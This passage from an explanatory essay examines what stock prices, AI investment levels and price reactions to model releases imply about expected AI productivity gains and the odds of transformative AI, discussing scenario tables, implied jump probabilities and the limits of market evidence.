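| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed chance | AI productivity relative to before the boom | AI's share of the economy | Extra GDP by 2030 |
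|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 times | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 times | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 times | 39% | 58% |

The extra GDP comes on top of ordinary growth. The "singularity" scenario still has much slower growth than the rate of more than 30% a year that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call transformative.

Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% yearly chance of a jump, which the investment data do not determine, because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether one will happen. They also point to the wide range of forecasts for human-level AI. Weighted by the scenarios' assumed chances, extra GDP averages 26% by 2030, and more than half of that comes from the singularity scenario. The average would fall to 12% if the yearly chance were 20%, and to 8.5% if it were 10%.

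An average gain of 26% equals three to four percentage points of extra growth a year. Roytburg describes a survey, which Halperin helped run, of groups ranging from the general public to AI researchers. Most respondents expected AI to add only about half a percentage point to growth, which is closer to the moderate scenario's 0.8 points a year. Investors may be more optimistic than the people surveyed, but the survey is some evidence that 50% is higher than most people believe.

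Wachter and Wachter use share prices only in the last step, to estimate the chance of a jump in each year after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500's price-dividend ratio was about 94, so dividends were 1.06% of the price. They add an assumed reward of 5% for holding shares to a real yield of 2.7% on 30-year government bonds, which gives a discount rate of about 8%. The textbook formula then implies that investors expect dividends to grow by about 8% − 1% = 7% a year after inflation. If all of that growth came from jumps that multiply productivity by 2.7, the yearly chance *p* would satisfy

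p × (2.7 − 1) = 7%, so p ≈ 4%.

The many-beliefs problem applies here too, because expected growth of 7% also fits a 7% yearly chance of doubling or a 1% chance of an eightfold jump. Wachter and Wachter can settle on a 4% chance only because they took the size of the jump from the investment data and assumed that future jumps would be the same size.

The 4% figure depends on several other assumptions:

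- If investors want only 3% a year extra for holding shares, expected dividend growth is 4.6% and the chance of a jump falls to 2.7%.
- If two percentage points of the growth come from ordinary progress, the chance also falls to 2.7%. With both changes, it is 1.6%.
- The formula uses dividends alone, but companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares. Buybacks make dividends per share grow faster than the companies' total payouts, so the formula overstates how fast the economy's profits have to grow.
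- Wachter and Wachter apply the growth rate of the whole S&P 500 to the AI sector, which makes sense only if AI eventually becomes most of the economy.

They call the 4% a back-of-the-envelope figure. It is best read as showing that the stock market's level is compatible with a small but meaningful chance of repeated jumps, not as a measurement of that chance.

The model also fits the earlier evidence from bonds, because with a relative risk aversion of 3 its safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, even in the version where AI dominates the economy.

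### Could the companies be wrong?

The investment reflects managers' beliefs, which can be too optimistic. Wachter and Wachter cite the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. If customers turn out to be unwilling to pay for more AI, the 2.7-fold jump will not have happened, and Wachter and Wachter say the buildout would be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

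*Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. It describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Almost 70% of their firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity. This does not directly contradict the model, because the jump of 2.7 times applies to the companies that supply AI, but their customers will keep paying only if they eventually benefit. The survey appeared early in 2026 and is already dated, given how quickly AI systems have improved. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson also argues that firms have to spend heavily on training and reorganisation before a new technology raises measured productivity.

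A race between the companies could also produce too much investment, even if every manager judged the technology correctly. When the winner takes most of a market, each company invests hoping to win, and together they build more than the market needs. Wachter and Wachter tested this by treating each company as though it expected to be the only survivor. Even then, the productivity jump needed to justify each company's own spending was large, ranging from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle.

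That test only partly answers the objection, because a company may invest to take customers from its rivals, which adds nothing to total output. Oracle's figure of 6.1 could reflect a plan to win a larger share of the cloud computing market as well as a belief about what AI can do.

Some errors would go in the other direction. Cautious managers might invest less than the technology justifies, and companies with market power might hold back capacity to keep prices high. The leaders of some AI companies also expect much more than the model's scenarios. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a data centre full of AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners. Wachter and Wachter translate this into 300 million additional workers producing $52 trillion a year. That would take about three further jumps, one more than in the singularity scenario. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has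 forecast that the economy will double in five or six years. But executives raising money have a reason to sound confident, so their companies' spending is better evidence of what they believe than their interviews are.

### The case against forecasting AI timelines from share prices

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave four reasons not to use share prices to predict when transformative AI will arrive, and later events have weakened one of them.

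AI companies can earn high profits only if humans keep control of the technology, since shares would be worthless after extinction. This affects changes in share prices as well as their levels. An impressive new model could raise both the chance of abundance and the chance of disaster, leaving the share price unchanged.

Even a safe breakthrough might not enrich shareholders. OpenAI had a cap on its investors' profits when Chow and his co-authors wrote their paper, and they thought a government could plausibly nationalise a company that developed transformative AI. Halperin now cites competition too, telling Roytburg that the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave the industry "kind of like Uber and Lyft", which make money but are less profitable than Google or Apple.

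They also objected that it was unclear which shares to look at, because some leading developers were private. If investors had expected OpenAI to build transformative AI within a year, no stock index would have shown it directly. This objection is weaker now that investors can buy shares in Anthropic and, through SpaceX, in xAI, although OpenAI is still private. But these shares have been listed for only a few months, which is too short to show how they respond to news about AI.

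Their remaining reason is that transformative AI might lower share prices by raising interest rates, as the previous section explained. Halperin called stocks "a giant pain in the butt" because they reflect so many things, and he still prefers real interest rates as a signal.

### The case for using price changes

Investors who think share prices are useful tend to look at changes and comparisons. One of them is Gil Luria, who leads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's new Astra model had achieved artificial general intelligence. When the stock market next opened, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%. Luria told Roytburg that the reaction showed up in other shares. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15%, and the Japanese investment company SoftBank rose by 2%. Both depend heavily on OpenAI,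 which had regained the lead after about a year behind. Luria said traders often sell Nvidia to buy CoreWeave.

On this reading, investors learned that OpenAI was more likely to win, which is different from learning that AI in general would be more capable. CoreWeave's debt also makes its share price exaggerate changes in the value of its business. Suppose a company's business is worth $100 billion and it owes $70 billion, which leaves shareholders with $30 billion. If the business gains 4.5%, the extra $4.5 billion all goes to shareholders, and the shares rise by 15%. Comparing CoreWeave's shares with those of a company without debt would therefore make its business appear to have gained about three times as much as it had.

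*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) proposes a more systematic test. If an announcement changes investors' beliefs about what AI agents can do, share prices should move differently for firms whose revenues or costs depend on those abilities. The method requires researchers to choose the dates and the exposed firms before looking at returns, and to avoid counting the same news twice. For example, the study does not list television coverage on February 23, 2026 as a separate event, because its effects would overlap with those of an event the next day.

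Comparing AI-exposed firms with unexposed ones deals fairly well with the objection about interest rates. If AI raises interest rates, all shares lose value, so the difference between the two groups is less affected. The correction is incomplete because higher rates most hurt companies whose profits are furthest in the future, and AI developers are often among them. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski compare firms this way and find that AI-exposed shares beat others around model releases.

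Others argue that investors pay too little attention to the technology for prices to reveal much. The forum post *my simple agi investment and insurance strategy* observes that investors have consistently bid up companies such as Nvidia after earnings reports, as if they raised their expectations of AI only when profits arrived. If so, share prices lag progress in AI, and a forecaster should watch the technology itself. Nvidia's fall after the release of Astra fits this view, but one day's return is weak evidence.

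The same post wrongly claims that the prices of Nasdaq futures, which are contracts to buy the index on a later date, show that investors expect business as usual. A trader can borrow money, buy the shares in the index and hold them until the date of the contract. The futures price therefore has to equal today's price plus interest, minus dividends, whatever investors think will happen to AI, and any optimism about AI is already in today's price.

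### What a level, a change or a gap can support

The level of a share price is the best guide to the average profit that investors expect, after allowing for risk. Anthropic's value makes sense only if its future profits are several times its current sales, so a forecaster can conclude that investors do not expect demand for AI to stagnate. To conclude anything about capability, the forecaster also needs outside estimates of at least how much the company would earn after a breakthrough and how much it is worth without one. With those, the forecaster can use the price level to calculate a market-implied probability of a breakthrough. If the forecaster thinks that half of the $900 billion in the earlier example reflects ordinary growth, every probability in the table halves.

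A price change can show the proportional change in the odds investors put on a breakthrough, even if the odds themselves are unknown. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, of which $900 billion rests on a breakthrough. If news adds $180 billion to its value and changes only the odds of the breakthrough, those odds must have risen by a fifth, perhaps from 30% to 36% or from 3% to 3.6%. A forecaster can therefore use the price change to update an estimate of the odds from another source.

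This works only if the news is about capability. Nvidia lost more than a fifth of its value between late August and mid-November. If 60% of its value rested on a breakthrough and nothing else had changed, the probability of a breakthrough would have fallen by more than a third. But some of the fall followed a report about the company's board, and The Straits Times also reports that investors worried about tighter scrutiny of data centres after the US midterm elections. Neither is evidence that AI will be less capable. Price changes in short windows around model releases are safer to use than changes over several months.

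A valuation gap between two AI developers is mainly evidence about which one investors expect to profit more. Anthropic's valuation is about 20% higher than OpenAI's target, which could reflect better products, lower costs or the public's new ability to trade Anthropic's shares. The gap would be the same if investors doubled their estimate of the odds of a breakthrough for both companies.

A valuation gap between AI companies and the rest of the market is more relevant to the capability investors expect, but it also has several possible causes. In Chen's model, AI shares can be more expensive than others because households buy them as insurance against losing income. Or investors may expect AI suppliers to prosper during the buildout without expecting the technology to transform other industries.

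The most informative pattern would be for a model release to raise the shares of several competing developers and their suppliers, and lower those of companies whose work the model could do. Higher expectations of what AI can do would explain this, but a shift in who leads the industry would not. If only one developer gained and its rivals lost, the price changes would be evidence about competition. A forecaster would need to see the first pattern after many releases, chosen in advance, before treating it as more than a modest reason to expect transformative AI sooner.
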